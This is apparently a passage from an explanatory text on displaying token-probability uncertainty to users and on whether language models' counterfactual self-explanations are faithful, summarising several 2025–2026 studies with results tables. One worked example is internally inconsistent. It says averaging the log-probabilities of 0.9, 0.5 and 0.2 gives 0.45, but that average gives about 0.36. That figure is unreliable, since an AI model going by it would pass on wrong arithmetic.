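A larger experiment found that token probabilities can make people more trusting. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or a shade of red behind each word.

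Colouring the words increased people's agreement with the model. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Scores for each step also led people to do fewer web searches and check fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The displays differed in the source of their scores as well as their level of detail, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The colours came from token probabilities, while the model estimated the other scores when asked. The colours also understated the uncertainty of long words. If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of producing all three is 0.09, which is an uncertainty of 91%. The display averaged their log-probabilities, which gives a probability of 0.45, so it showed an uncertainty of 55%.

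Some newer tools show alternatives as well as probabilities. *TokenScope* (2026), a tool for examining generated code, lists the alternatives to each token and lets the reader select one for the model to continue from. This helps with the problem of wording, because the reader can see whether an alternative leads to a different program or the same one with another variable name. *Beyond One Output* (2026) combines many outputs into one graph, merging words with similar meanings so that different phrasings of an answer can share a path. Language-model researchers helped develop it, which leaves open whether such displays help other people judge an answer.

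### Asking the model

Asking the model why it answered "Sydney" may produce a good guess about why that token had a high logit, but it can't explain why this run differed from the runs that produced "Canberra". The random number that selected "Sydney" never enters the network. When the user asks, the model receives the conversation with "Sydney" already in it, and its reply, such as "Sydney is the largest city", is sampled in the same way. The model's internal values at the position just before "Sydney" still contain information about how likely that token was, but nothing ensures that they affect the reply.

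Researchers can test one kind of self-explanation by asking a model how the input would have to change for its answer to change, then giving it the altered input to see whether the answer changes as intended. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran this test on seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*. The altered text produced the intended answer in 42% to 99% of cases on film reviews, depending on the model, but in only 0% to 13% on school mathematics.

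In one mathematics problem, Llama 3.1 70B correctly gave the weight of a box as 16 pounds. When asked to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, it increased the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. It then answered the changed problem with 26. Since the models had to answer without any working, such failures reflect weak mental arithmetic as well as poor self-prediction.

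When the model's context included the earlier conversation, the success rate on mathematics rose to between 17% and 86%. The increase is not good evidence of better explanations, because the model could repeat the target answer from the conversation. A fair test has to present the altered problem without that conversation.

More recent models were better at changing their answers, but not at finding what their answers depended on. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, on predictions such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million. They asked each model for a prediction on every combination of a few features, which let them calculate the smallest change that would alter each answer.

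When asked for any change that worked, o3 always found one. But in 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest values available, 10,000 square feet and four floors. That house would be expensive by almost any standard, so we learn little from the reply about where o3's threshold is. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. In a task on predicting income, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the exact smallest change in 15% of cases on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

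Random variation doesn't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times and sampled Llama 3.3 70B's predictions at temperature 1. Of the changes that had originally failed, 91% failed under every wording.

When any edit that reverses a model's answer counts as a success, model size strongly affects the success rate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often a model's own edit reversed its answer, averaged over three ways of asking.

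| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Llama, 1B and 70B | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen, 1.5B and 72B | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama, 1B and 70B | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen, 1.5B and 72B | 51.4% | 93.6% |

These results fit those of Mayne and colleagues, who found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at finding the smallest change. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse almost any competent reader's verdict, so a large model can succeed by knowing the language well, without any special knowledge of itself. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to name the decisive words before editing moved its edits closer to the words people had marked as important, but didn't consistently make the edits better at reversing its answer. An explanation can therefore look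 more sensible to a person without being more accurate.

Systematic tests on the prompt identify influential passages better than asking the model which ones mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rank the parts of news articles by their importance to its own summaries. They then removed the top-ranked parts and gave the ranking a higher score the more the summary changed. On one set of articles, the model's own ranking scored 10.5, compared with 12.7 for the best version of MExGen, a systematic testing method. On another set, the model's ranking scored 13.5 and MExGen's scored 14.1. For Granite 3.3, a smaller IBM model, MExGen using log-probabilities scored about twice as high as the model's own ranking.

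A model's explanation of its own answer is still an easy source of ideas to test. Suppose the toy model generates the explanation that it would have answered "Canberra" if the prompt had mentioned the seat of government. Running each version of the prompt 200 times is enough to detect a rise in "Canberra" answers from 64% to 80%. If the share doesn't change, the explanation is probably wrong. If it rises, the explanation is right about the effect of the prompt, but not necessarily about the original run.
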